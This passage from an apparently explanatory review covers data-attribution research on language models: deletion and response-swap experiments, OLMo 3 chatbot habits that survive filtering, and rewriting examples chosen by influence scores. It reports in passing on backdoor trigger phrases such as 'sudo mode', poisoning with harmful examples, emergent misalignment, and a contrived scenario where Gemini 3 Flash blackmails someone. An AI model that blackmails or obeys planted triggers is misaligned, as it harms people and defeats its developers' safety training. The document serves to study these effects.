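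Deleting the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than the baseline did for every pattern and every set of starting parameters. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the high-scoring sentences also lowered accuracy more than deleting sentences chosen by BM25. Five patterns appeared in enough sentences to delete 60,000 of those sentences at random, and this also lowered accuracy less than deleting the high-scoring ones.

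Deleting sentences that scored high for a pattern lowered the model's accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for deleting sentences that scored high for a different pattern. This is good evidence that attribution scores can identify pretraining data that affects a model's choices.

The drops were largest for patterns that the models had barely learned. The rank correlation between a pattern's original accuracy and its extra drop was −0.78. One pattern with a large drop had an original accuracy of only 31%. Dai and colleagues suggest that in such cases the deletions may have changed how the models handle the test sentences' templates rather than what they know about grammar. But there were exceptions, such as pairs that depend on the word "only". The models were right on 82% of these pairs, and deleting the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy by 42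 points more than the baseline did.

A group of examples can have a large effect even if each example's effect is negligible. If 60,000 sentences contribute equally to a 12-point drop, each accounts for 0.0002 points. The scores could not have predicted the size of this drop, because Dai and colleagues divided each score by the length of the training gradient. They note that their test does not show that scores predict the size of an effect. The test used 270 trained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours, with language models less than a hundredth the size of the one Chang and colleagues studied.

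### Changes in the speed of learning

The effect of a deletion can depend as much on when researchers measure it as on which examples they delete. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied induction heads, which are components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. They replaced the loss on a query with a measure of how well a head does this, and computed gradients only for that head's parameters. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters.

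The researchers scored the data from the part of training in which induction heads appear. In the smallest model, the top 10% of examples accounted for about half of the total positive influence. Many of these examples were highly repetitive, such as XML files and strings of meaningless characters. The researchers then reran that part of training, either ignoring the highest-scoring examples, up to 10% of the data, or training on them again. Ignoring them delayed or weakened the heads, while repeating them made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or repeating the same number of random examples made little difference.

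Artificial text with similar repetition also raised the heads' scores. At the end of the training period, they were 10% to 16% higher, for example 0.352 instead of 0.304 in the model with 70 million parameters. The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text, measured by the loss, improved or worsened along with these scores.

In most cases, however, the heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers ignored the influential examples, repeated them or left the data alone. Induction heads even began to develop when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples during this period. Copying repeated text lowers the loss on much ordinary data, so the model could still learn the same skill from the remaining examples, but more slowly. The measured effect of the high-scoring data would have been clear halfway through this period but might have almost disappeared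 once the heads had caught up.

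## Chatbot habits that survive filtering in OLMo 3

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model on example prompts and responses, which makes it behave like a chatbot. SFT datasets are far smaller than pretraining corpora, so it is practical to delete the highest-scoring examples and train again. When Rosser and Lee did this with OLMo 3 in July 2026, most of the chatbot's habits survived. An earlier study had found that influence functions performed poorly on fine-tuned chatbots.

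### Finding examples of a known kind

In a paper first released in September 2024, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two open chatbots on small datasets where they knew which examples should matter. They tested gradient similarity, two influence function methods with approximate Hessians, and a simpler method that compares the model's internal representations of a training example and a query. For each query, they checked whether the top-scoring example was of the right kind.

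One dataset mixed 20 harmful examples with benign ones. In another, the right training examples were those in the same category as the query, such as the same emotion or type of arithmetic problem. A third contained backdoors, which are trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" that make a model comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often the top-scoring example for Llama-2 7B was of the right kind. DataInf is one of the two methods that use a Hessian.

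| Right kind of example | Gradient similarity | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, when half the data were harmful | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful, when 8% of the data were harmful | 0.1% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Same emotion, out of 5 | 26.7% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Same grammar exercise, out of 10 | 14.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Same type of arithmetic, out of 10 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
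| Same trigger phrase, out of 5 | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

In the second row, a random pick would have been right 8% of the time. Yet the 20 harmful examples mattered as a group, because fine-tuning on them together with 230 benign examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.24% to 90.48%.

These tests check whether a method finds examples of the expected kind, not whether removing them changes the model. Li and colleagues, however, also fine-tuned models on only the examples each method selected. For emotions and grammar, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced more accurate models than those chosen by influence functions.

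They offer three explanations for the poor results. The first is the error in approximating the inverse Hessian. The second is that fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence. The parameters kept moving after the loss had leveled off, and the accuracy of the influence scores fluctuated. The third, which they consider the most fundamental, is that a model's parameters can change without changing its behavior.

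In the case described earlier, equally large parameter changes had very different effects, but a large difference in parameters can also have little effect. The model trained on harmful examples and the one trained on the mixture were 0.16 apart in parameter space, farther than either was from the original chatbot, yet their success rates on harmful requests differed by only 0.47 percentage points. Different datasets can therefore produce different parameters but almost the same behavior, and deleting the data that distinguish them would then change behavior very little.

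### Seven habits and four kinds of score

Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, studied habits that appear in ordinary fine-tuning. They used OLMo 3, a family of language models whose developers publish the training data for every stage. They started from the 7-billion-parameter model after mid-training, a stage that follows pretraining and adds 100 billion tokens concentrated on math, code, instruction following and worked reasoning. They then fine-tuned this model on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the official supervised fine-tuning dataset.

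To save compute, they trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter, which adds pairs of small matrices to the model's layers and leaves the original parameters fixed. The resulting chatbot gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the published chatbot.

They looked for habits that set the fine-tuned model apart from the mid-trained one, partly by questioning the models themselves. They also used SURF, an automated search for prompts that bring out a given failure, which Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Chunky Post-Training*. They chose seven habits:

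- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

They then scored every training document for each habit in four ways:

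- **LLM judge.** Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the document and rates it from −5 to 5. Its instructions are to ignore the topic and look for patterns in the response that could encourage the habit, even indirectly.
- **Probe.** A larger OLMo model writes responses that show the habit strongly and others that show its opposite. A logistic regression learns to tell them apart from the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while reading a text. The score is ŵᵀ(h(x) − μ), where h(x) is the document's average activation, μ is the average over all training documents, and ŵ is the direction the regression learned.
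- **Activation shift.** For prompts that bring out the habit, Rosser and Lee measure how fine-tuning changed the average activations. A document's score is the extent to which fine-tuning shifted its own activations in the same direction.
- **EK-FAC.** This is the influence function approximation described earlier, applied to queries that show the habit.

Only EK-FAC estimates what reweighting a document would do to the model. The judge and the probe measure how closely the document resembles the habit. The activation method compares changes inside the model, which show the result of training but don't identify the documents that caused it.

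### Removing the highest-scoring documents

For each habit and method, Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of documents, retrained the adapter from the mid-trained model, and repeated the 100-question evaluation. They then did the same with the top 25%. Except in the case of refusal, neither removal generally reduced the habits more than removing the same number of documents at random.

The most surprising result is that removing the 2,500 highest-scoring documents did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often, even though few of the 25,000 documents contain similar wording. Only about 50 (0.2%) combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and about 300 contain the word "feeling".

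One removal appeared to work. After Rosser and Lee deleted the documents that the probe had flagged for ethical frameworks, the model mentioned such frameworks much less. But it also scored like the mid-trained model on every other habit, so the fine-tuning seemed to have failed altogether. A behavior can become less frequent because the model has become a worse chatbot, and testing only that behavior would not show this.

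For both-sides framing, they also removed progressively more data, using the judge's ranking. The habit declined, but it also declined when they removed data at random, and the judge's ranking never reduced it more than random removal did.

Most of the habits also appeared after training on narrow data. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Bold formatting and validating feelings were less prominent than after training on the full mixture, and refusal did not increase.

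They then added back the quarter of the documents that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. The model trained on coding problems plus these documents refused more often than the model trained on everything except the top 10%. For refusal, then, the scores identified documents that weaken the habit when removed and restore it when added.

This success may depend on the method and the amount of data removed. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning data for refusal in an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B, and deleted 2.5% of it. On one set of harmful prompts, deleting the examples EK-FAC identified as supporting refusal lowered the safety score from 0.792 to 0.784, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.763. Doubling the weight of those EK-FAC identified as supportive should have raised the score, but it fell to 0.779.

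Luo and colleagues' main experiments concerned abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. In four models, deleting or upweighting the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects, but replacing the responses in those examples had much larger ones. Rosser and Lee removed four to ten times as large a share of the data and found that the judge and the probe were the most effective methods for refusal.

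Rosser and Lee retrained the model after removing the double asterisks that mark bold text in the training documents, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. Bold text had seemed the easiest habit to remove because anyone can find it in the data.

### A test with a known cause

These failures might simply mean that the scoring methods do not work. To check, Rosser and Lee built a dataset with a known source of bad behavior by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior beyond the subject of the harmful examples. Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not cause it. They then used each method to choose 6,000 documents to remove, retrained the model, and collected 100 answers to each of eight questions.

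| Method of choosing 6,000 documents | Share of removed documents that were harmful | Harmful documents left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 163 | 0.0% |
| True labels | 100% | 0 | 0.0% |

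Filtering with the judge or the probe removed most or all of the misalignment, so both can find a source of bad behavior that is distinct from the rest of the data. EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 percentage points, even though 71% of the documents it removed were harmful. With about 800 answers per model, that difference is roughly one standard error, before counting variation between training runs.

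The activation method left 191 more harmful documents in the data than EK-FAC did, but the model trained on that data showed half as much misalignment, so the number of harmful documents removed does not determine the effect. EK-FAC may have missed the documents that contribute most to misalignment, or removed ordinary conversations that would have counteracted it. Training noise may also explain part of the difference. A method can be fairly good at finding relevant documents even if removing the ones it finds barely changes the model's behavior.

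The test was also much easier than the main experiment, because half of the documents were harmful and Rosser and Lee removed half of the dataset. In Li and colleagues' tests, gradient methods also did well when half the data were harmful, but failed when only 8% were. Success on the finance mixture doesn't show that the judge or the probe could find a cause present in 0.2% of the documents, or one with no visible sign in the text.

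### Taught and elicited habits

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations for the habits that survived. The first is that fine-tuning teaches them through faint signals spread over nearly all the data. The second is that the mid-trained model already has these habits as part of one or more assistant personas, the characters it can play when it answers a user. Fine-tuning would then elicit a persona along with its habits.

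Faint signals of this kind exist in subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, gave a teacher model a preference for one animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student then named that animal as its favorite more often.

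They then ranked the sequences with EK-FAC and gradient similarity, and compared students trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ranking sometimes worked well. Training on the top 30% of examples by EK-FAC score was enough to give it the full preference for dogs. But for OLMo 3 7B, the difference between the two groups was within the noise for two of the three animals with either method.

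Scoring individual tokens generally worked better than scoring whole examples. Weckbecker and colleagues suggest that the signal is in a few tokens scattered across many examples, so averaging over an example loses part of it. Rosser and Lee's failed removals therefore do not rule out the first explanation.

Rosser and Lee find the second explanation more likely for most of the habits. The mid-training data already included Tülu 3, a chatbot dataset from which the developers drew part of the later SFT data. In one check, Rosser and Lee made the mid-trained model begin its reasoning with "Okay." In another, they counted only its usable answers. Both changes brought its behavior closer to that of the fine-tuned model. For some habits they closed the gap, so fine-tuning had mostly made the model act as an assistant more consistently.

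Gaps remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal, the three habits that were weaker or absent after training on coding problems. In another test, a published chatbot's answers were cut off just before a habit appeared, and both models continued them. By this test, fine-tuning taught refusal and validating feelings, but most of the other habits were already present before it.

Other research also suggests that a pretrained model needs little training to act as an assistant. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, 2024) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing poetry, made it follow other instructions too, such as requests for recipes. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in chatbots' activations that corresponds to acting as an assistant. Pushing the activations of two base models, which had not been trained as chatbots,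 in this direction tended to make them describe themselves as helpful kinds of people.

If mid-training supplied the habits, filtering should work better on a model that skipped it. Rosser and Lee tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 3 directly after pretraining, for four times as long. The model became a coherent assistant with mostly the same habits. Removing high-scoring documents was somewhat more effective than before, especially for validating feelings at the 10% level. Training on narrow data also reproduced the habits less fully. Both results fit the second explanation. However, models that showed a habit less often also tended to be worse assistants, so part of the apparent success may come from a general loss of quality.

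Elicitation does not explain every case. The habit of validating feelings survived filtering in the mid-trained model even though Rosser and Lee's test indicated that fine-tuning had taught it. The training data may have contained enough substitutes for the deleted documents, such as sympathetic responses that never use the word "valid".

### How redundancy hides a cause

Both explanations imply that the causes are redundant, meaning that many different subsets of the data would produce the same habit. A simple model shows how redundancy can defeat even a perfect ranking. Suppose any of 25,000 documents can help elicit a habit, and training on n of them gives a behavior rate of

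90% × (1 − e^(−n/2,000))

Suppose another habit depends on just 1,000 of the documents, and training on m of those gives a rate of 90% × (1 − e^(−m/500)). Removing documents would have these effects:

| Documents removed | Rate of the habit any document can elicit | Rate of the habit 1,000 documents teach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 78% |
| Random 10% | 90% | 75% |
| Highest-scoring 10% | 90% | 0% |
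| Random 90% | 64% | 16% |

The middle column resembles both-sides framing, which declined only as Rosser and Lee removed more data. It declined no faster when they used the judge's ranking to choose what to remove than when they chose at random. The last column resembles refusal, which training on coding problems did not produce.

Every leave-one-out effect in the middle column is negligible, as with the ten identical points in the line-fitting example. Deleting one document from the full dataset lowers the rate by less than a millionth of a percentage point, but the same document would raise it by about 0.045 points if it were the only one in the dataset.

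Some unwanted habits do have a small, identifiable cause. Murray and colleagues found that the Tülu 3 chatbot, trained on the dataset of the same name, often denied true facts about inventions. For example, when asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he did not. They traced the habit to about 250 of the dataset's 940,000 examples. These examples correctly reject false claims in the same format, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane.

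Murray and colleagues then trained models with different numbers of these examples. Using fewer of them, or adding examples that accept true claims, made the models deny true facts less often. But the models rejected false claims more than 90% of the time in every case. The examples therefore contributed a good deal to the unwanted denials but very little to the intended rejections, which the model could learn from other data.

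### Objections from readers

One commenter on Rosser and Lee's post called its title mildly misleading, and the two agreed that their results don't apply to filtering pretraining data. Another pointed out that much of OLMo 3's mid-training data resembles the SFT data, so deleting SFT examples leaves many similar ones in mid-training. Rosser and Lee agreed, and said this was why they had repeated some experiments without mid-training.

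The most specific challenge concerned bold text. A reader ran a quick replication with help from Claude, an AI model, and found that removing bold from the right training data did reduce bolding. The reader thought the original experiment had changed only the coding data, but the post describes removing bold markers from the training data in general.

The same reader could not reproduce the original gap, in which fine-tuning raised bolding from 29% to 96%. In the replication, the mid-trained model already used bold in 69% of its answers, possibly because the questions were different. That rate would support the view that much of the habit predates fine-tuning, but the success of removing bold would mean that the fine-tuning data still affect it. The reader warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways, so the bolding result is unsettled.

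Another commenter had seen a similar effect in research on hidden preferences. Removing every example that seemed likely to transmit a preference had not stopped the model from acquiring it. The commenter suspected that the features that select a persona are spread across the text in ways people cannot recognize. One author replied that an expert might find a slight slant in every document. If so, a better judge could detect the slant, but removing those documents would leave almost no data.

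### Scores without a small necessary set

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* explains that attribution usually tries to predict the effect of removing a little data. This suits behaviors that depend on a few examples but works poorly for behaviors that any large enough subset of the data would produce. The researchers studied the latter in Gemini by swapping responses between models instead of only deleting them.

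For these behaviors, an accurate influence score would be close to zero for every example. Sorting near-zero scores still produces a top 10%, but small approximation errors could determine which examples it includes. Normalized scores make the problem harder to notice, because they can look large even when every predicted effect is tiny.

By contrast, a high score from a judge or a probe identifies a document that resembles the habit and might help teach it to a model that lacks it. Rosser and Lee tested this for refusal by adding high-scoring documents to a coding dataset that did not produce refusals. That experiment shows that a set of documents is sufficient to teach the behavior in a given context, but not that they are necessary in the full dataset, where other documents may have the same effect.

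The scores also depend on which data the researchers include in the search. If OLMo 3 learned during mid-training to present both sides of a question, a ranking of the 25,000 fine-tuning documents can at best identify those that elicit the habit. Finding the documents the model learned it from would require scoring the mid-training data too, and testing those scores would mean repeating at least part of a 100-billion-token training run.

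## Dropping examples compared with replacing their responses

Deleting high-scoring examples from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data left most of the chatbot's habits in place. Developers can instead keep the prompts and replace the responses. In two experiments from 2026, replacing the responses to a small share of the prompts changed a model's behavior substantially, while deleting the same examples had little or no reliable effect. Only one of the experiments used attribution scores to choose the examples.

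### The predicted effect of a replacement

The influence function covers replacements as well as deletions. Koh and Liang consider moving a small weight ε from an example z to an altered version z′, so that training minimizes

(1/N) Σ loss(zᵢ, θ) + ε · loss(z′, θ) − ε · loss(z, θ)

The derivation is the same as for a single example, and the measurement changes at a rate of score(z′) − score(z). Replacing the example completely means moving its whole weight of 1/N, so

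predicted change from replacing z = (score(z′) − score(z)) / N

Deleting z gives only the second part, −score(z)/N. A ranking of the original examples leaves out the first part, which depends on the new version. The two versions don't have to be similar, so the formula also applies to text.

The earlier line-fitting example, which has ten identical points at x = 3 and y = 6, shows how much the two interventions can differ. We can delete one of these copies, or we can change its y from 6 to 3, which puts it on the same line as the other ten points.

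| Copies altered | Drop in slope after deleting them | Drop in slope after changing y to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.082 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.426 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.90 |

Deleting one copy changes the slope only a little because the line already passes close to it. Changing the copy's y makes it evidence for a lower slope, and the effect is about nine times as large. The effects of several changes also add up exactly, because the Hessian in this problem depends only on the x values. Deleting all ten copies gives the same slope as changing all ten, but the first few changes move the slope far more than the first few deletions.

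In a two-class classifier, switching an example's label also has a larger predicted effect than deleting the example. Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, showed that the effect is 1/(1 − p) times as large, where p is the probability the model gives to the original label. The factor is 2 when p is 0.5, 10 when p is 0.9 and 100 when p is 0.99. It grows with p because switching the label of an example the model predicted well creates a large error for training to correct.

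Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, estimated how many training examples they would have to alter to flip one prediction of a logistic regression:

| Training data | Number of examples | Labels to switch | Examples to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 67 | 440 |
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 139 | 637 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 49 | 412 |

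When Yang and colleagues switched the labels they had found and retrained, 72% to 87% of the predictions on these datasets flipped. A chatbot's response has no single opposite, so the factor of 1/(1 − p) does not apply directly. It nearly does in preference training, where a researcher can switch which of two responses counts as the better one. But the reason replacement can have a larger effect than deletion still applies. Deleting a response the model would have given anyway changes little, because the model learns little from it, while replacing it with a very different response can teach the model something new.

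### Swapping responses between two pipelines

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an earlier post by the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports that Gemini models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) scored much like the production models on a range of safety tests. One reader replied that Gemini's later safety training might be weak. Either way, the unwanted behaviors were already present after SFT, so the team looked for their causes in the SFT data.

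In June 2026, Google DeepMind published experiments on three traits of Gemini 3 Flash, with automated graders scoring each one:

- **Date confusion** is doubting that the year is 2026. The test consists of 800 requests to summarize documents from 2026, and the score is the share of responses that express such doubt.
- **Blackmail** is measured in a highly contrived scenario that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone. The score is the share of attempts in which it does.
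- **Negative emotion** is what the model expresses when the researchers repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. The grader rates its intensity from 0 to 10.

The team compared two SFT pipelines, each with a pretrained model, a set of prompts and a set of responses. Gemini's pipeline produces a model with the traits, while OLMo 3's does not. Swapping one part at a time between them can show which part a trait comes from.

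For the main comparison, the team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's dataset in every run and changed only the responses. One run used the dataset's own responses, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Other runs used new responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the responses came from the OLMo dataset. The results with Kimi's and GLM's responses contrasted with Gemini's in a similar way. A student model's scores roughly followed those of the teacher that had written its responses, but the teachers showed more date confusion and less blackmail than their students.

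Negative emotion, by contrast, declined when the team replaced Gemini's prompts with OLMo's, and it depended little on which model had written the responses.

The blackmail comparison may be flawed, because the OLMo model almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail and may have lacked the ability to take it. But this does not explain the result for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini noticed the opportunity only slightly less often after training on the OLMo responses than after training on other models' responses, yet it was least likely to act on the opportunity after training on the OLMo responses.

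### Swapping and dropping the same prompts

The team then mixed the two sets of responses, using Gemini's for a random share of the prompts and the OLMo responses for the rest. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The blackmail results were noisier, and fewer Gemini responses seemed to be enough to produce the behavior.

The team then guessed which prompts might matter and had an automated grader find them. The grader looked for prompts where either the Gemini or the OLMo response had a certain feature:

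| Feature of either response | Prompts, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Mentions that the situation might be a simulation | 2,327 |
| Mentions a date | 734 |
| Plays a role | 540 |
| Refuses the request | 210 |
| Refuses a request from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset | 89 |

For most of these subsets, the team trained four models. The first used Gemini's responses on the subset and the OLMo responses elsewhere, and the second did the reverse. The team trained the other two without the subset, one on Gemini's responses to the remaining prompts and one on the OLMo responses.

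Using Gemini's responses for only the 734 prompts with dates was enough to produce date confusion. Using OLMo's responses for those prompts and Gemini's for all the others removed the confusion. The same was true of blackmail and the 540 prompts with role-playing. But dropping either subset had almost no effect on the corresponding behavior.

These runs show that deleting a set of examples can have little effect on a model's behavior even when replacing the responses in those examples has a large effect. They do not test whether attribution scores would have found these sets, because researchers chose them using guesses and a grader.

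The date result is easy to understand, since the swapped responses directly show the model how to treat a date. The role-playing result is more surprising, but it is less specific because almost every subset affected blackmail, even the 89 refusals, which make up less than 1% of the data. Only the date subset changed date confusion more than random mixing would predict. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini often blackmails because it is inclined to play roles, and that a student that learns this inclination also picks up blackmail.

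### Why dropping did so little

A simple calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose a model's tendency to doubt the date is a weighted average over its training responses, where each Gemini response counts as 1 and each OLMo response as 0. Responses to the 734 prompts with dates each have a weight of 50, because those prompts resemble the test, and responses to the other 9,266 each have a weight of 1.

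| Responses to prompts with dates | Responses to other prompts | Tendency to doubt the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 100% |
| OLMo | Gemini | 20% |
| Dropped | Gemini | 100% |
| Gemini | OLMo | 80% |
| Dropped | OLMo | 0% |

Dropping the prompts with dates from the all-Gemini dataset changes nothing because the remaining responses all favor the same tendency, although each has little weight. Every response in that dataset also has an attribution score of exactly zero, because reweighting identical values cannot change their average. But replacing a single Gemini response to a prompt with a date lowers the tendency by 0.11 percentage points. The scores correctly predict that dropping responses will not change the tendency, but they contain no information about the effect of replacing them.

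The remaining Gemini responses would not all express doubt about the date. They might contain milder versions of the behavior or fit a persona that has it. Google DeepMind could not tell which of these explained the gap.

The team calls its two subsets both sufficient and necessary, but they fail the usual test of necessity because the behavior remained when the team dropped them altogether. They are necessary only in the sense that replacing their responses removes the behavior. Replacing the responses takes away Gemini's and also adds hundreds of demonstrations of different behavior, and the experiment with dropped prompts suggests that the added demonstrations caused most of the change.

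Removal-based attribution suits only behaviors that depend on a few examples. Google DeepMind gives two other reasons to prefer replacing responses. First, researchers can change as much of the data as they like without shrinking the dataset, and a model trained on a very small dataset would overfit. Second, replacing a response changes the model more than dropping the example, so the effect is easier to measure. The team compares replacing responses to activation patching, an interpretability method in which researchers replace a component's activations with those from another prompt instead of setting them to zero.

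Dropping examples also changes the mix of prompts, which may itself carry information. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that student agents trained on a biased teacher's filtered outputs still picked up its traits. The filter removed 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's outputs but almost none of the control teachers', so the selection of surviving prompts could have revealed the trait. However, heavy filtering was not required, since the traits also transferred in larger models for which the filter kept most of the data.

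### Which explanations the swaps weaken

Google DeepMind began with seven possible reasons why filtering SFT data fails. The experiments weaken several of them, at least for date confusion and blackmail:

| Possible reason | Evidence from the swaps |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the behavior escape the filter | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning passes on traits through unrelated data | Weakened, because the teacher and student started from different parameters |
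| SFT tells the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts a Gemini persona from pretraining | Simple versions weakened, because the three traits responded differently |
| The SFT data as a whole suggest an assistant with the trait | Mildly supported by the gradual effect of random mixing |
| The SFT prompts leave the behavior open, and the model falls back on pretraining | Weakened, because the traits depended on the responses |
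| Certain prompts cause the behavior whatever the responses | Weakened for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixes the behavior, and no SFT data can change it | Weakened, because the OLMo responses removed it |

The two remaining explanations for date confusion and blackmail are hard to tell apart because both predict that the behavior will survive the removal of its obvious examples and decline gradually as other responses replace Gemini's. For negative emotion, the prompts may matter more. Gemini's own prompts might leave room for the behavior, or some of them might have led the teacher to write frustrated responses.

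Because behaviors passed easily from teacher to student, the team concludes that a developer could first train a teacher model to have the desired behavior, for example with reinforcement learning, and then train later models on its responses. The teacher must not have the unwanted trait, and the student may also pick up the teacher's other traits.

### Rewriting examples chosen by attribution scores

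Luo and colleagues used attribution scores to choose the examples and then compared several ways of altering them. In their main experiments, on abstention, they fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from a version of the Tülu 3 dataset.

The query consisted of 300 questions that a model should not answer, each paired with a short statement that the model could not answer reliably. EK-FAC scores estimated how each training example affected the average log-probability of these statements. For each model, the researchers selected the 1,600 examples with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest, 2.5% of the data each. If the scores are accurate, the first set makes the model more likely to abstain and the second makes it less likely.

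They then retrained the model after one of these changes:

- deleting the selected examples
- doubling their weight
- replacing each response with one of 80 general statements of abstention
- replacing each response with one of 20 statements of compliance

They measured the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, known as abstention recall. Another language model judged the responses.

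The researchers tried a range of weights and altered 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600, but found no consistent relation between the dose and the weak effects of deletion and doubling. Deleting the highest-scoring examples sometimes raised recall. If the scores had been accurate and the effects additive, deleting more of these examples should have lowered recall further.

Rewriting gave a much clearer pattern. The table shows how recall changed when the new responses abstained:

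| Model | Recall with original responses | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | +3.1 points | +7.5 points | +13.6 points |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 0.0 | +8.6 | +15.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | +5.5 | +20.8 | +7.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | +3.3 | +12.8 | +16.4 |

The effect generally grew with the number of rewritten examples. Rewriting also lowered precision, the share of the model's abstentions that were appropriate. For OLMo 2 7B, precision fell from 77% to 71% after rewriting the highest-scoring examples and to 68% after rewriting the lowest-scoring ones. Overall accuracy stayed close to 70% because the extra correct abstentions offset the extra mistaken ones.

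### Intervention effect and selection advantage

The intervention effect is the change in behavior compared with a model trained on the original data. The selection advantage is how much larger that effect is for the selected examples than for the same number of random ones. In OLMo 2 7B, rewriting the highest-scoring examples had an intervention effect of 12.8 points and rewriting random examples had an effect of 3.3 points, so the selection advantage was 9.5 points.

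A method can do well on one of these quantities and badly on the other. If rewriting any 1,600 responses raised recall by 12 points, the intervention effect would be large, but choosing responses by their scores would have added nothing. A deletion can also beat the random-removal baseline but barely change the behavior.

The advantage over random selection also depended on the model and on which end of the ranking was rewritten. For Gemma, rewriting the lowest-scoring examples beat random rewriting by only 1.9 points, while rewriting the highest-scoring ones beat it by 15.3. In the other three models, rewriting the lowest-scoring examples gave the larger advantage.

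Rewriting responses also had more effect than deleting examples when Luo and colleagues studied refusal in OLMo 2 7B. The scores below come from five safety benchmarks, where higher means safer. "Top" refers to the examples with the highest attribution scores for refusal. The rewritten responses were refusals.

| Benchmark | Original data | Top deleted | Random deleted | Top rewritten | Random rewritten |
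|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (harmful prompts) | 0.792 | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Do Anything Now | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.673 |
| TrustLLM | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.728 | 0.803 | 0.758 |
| WildGuardTest | 0.937 | 0.947 | 0.921 | 0.952 | 0.917 |
| HarmBench | 0.841 | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.859 | 0.844 |

On all five benchmarks, deleting random examples made the model less safe than deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal. The differences are small and may be noise, but they are no evidence that the ranking predicts the effect of deletion. Rewriting the top-ranked examples improved safety on all five benchmarks, while rewriting random examples made little difference or slightly lowered the scores. The gap between rewriting top-ranked and random examples was 8.5 points on WildJailbreak but only 1.5 on HarmBench.

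The gains probably came with more refusals of harmless requests. On XSTest, a benchmark for such refusals, the score fell from 0.516 to 0.252 after the researchers rewrote the top examples, but only to 0.504 after they rewrote random ones. Rewriting responses in the opposite direction made the model less safe and also lowered the XSTest score, so a lower score does not always mean more refusals. Luo and colleagues suggest that the side effect arose because their query covered many kinds of harmful requests.

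### What the scores contribute

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores identify examples with "intervention leverage", where a new response has an unusually large effect. They acknowledge that this is not what the scores predict, because rewriting replaces the original response with new content.

Under the formula for replacements, rewriting a top example removes a response that supposedly supports abstention. That removal should lower recall, so any gain must come from the new response. One of the highest-scoring examples was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the original response already declined to give one. Rewriting a bottom example should raise recall in two ways, by removing a response that works against abstention and by adding one that supports it. One of these examples was a question about the similarity of two obscure musical works,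 and the original response gave a confident answer. Rewriting the bottom examples did have the larger effect in three of the four models.

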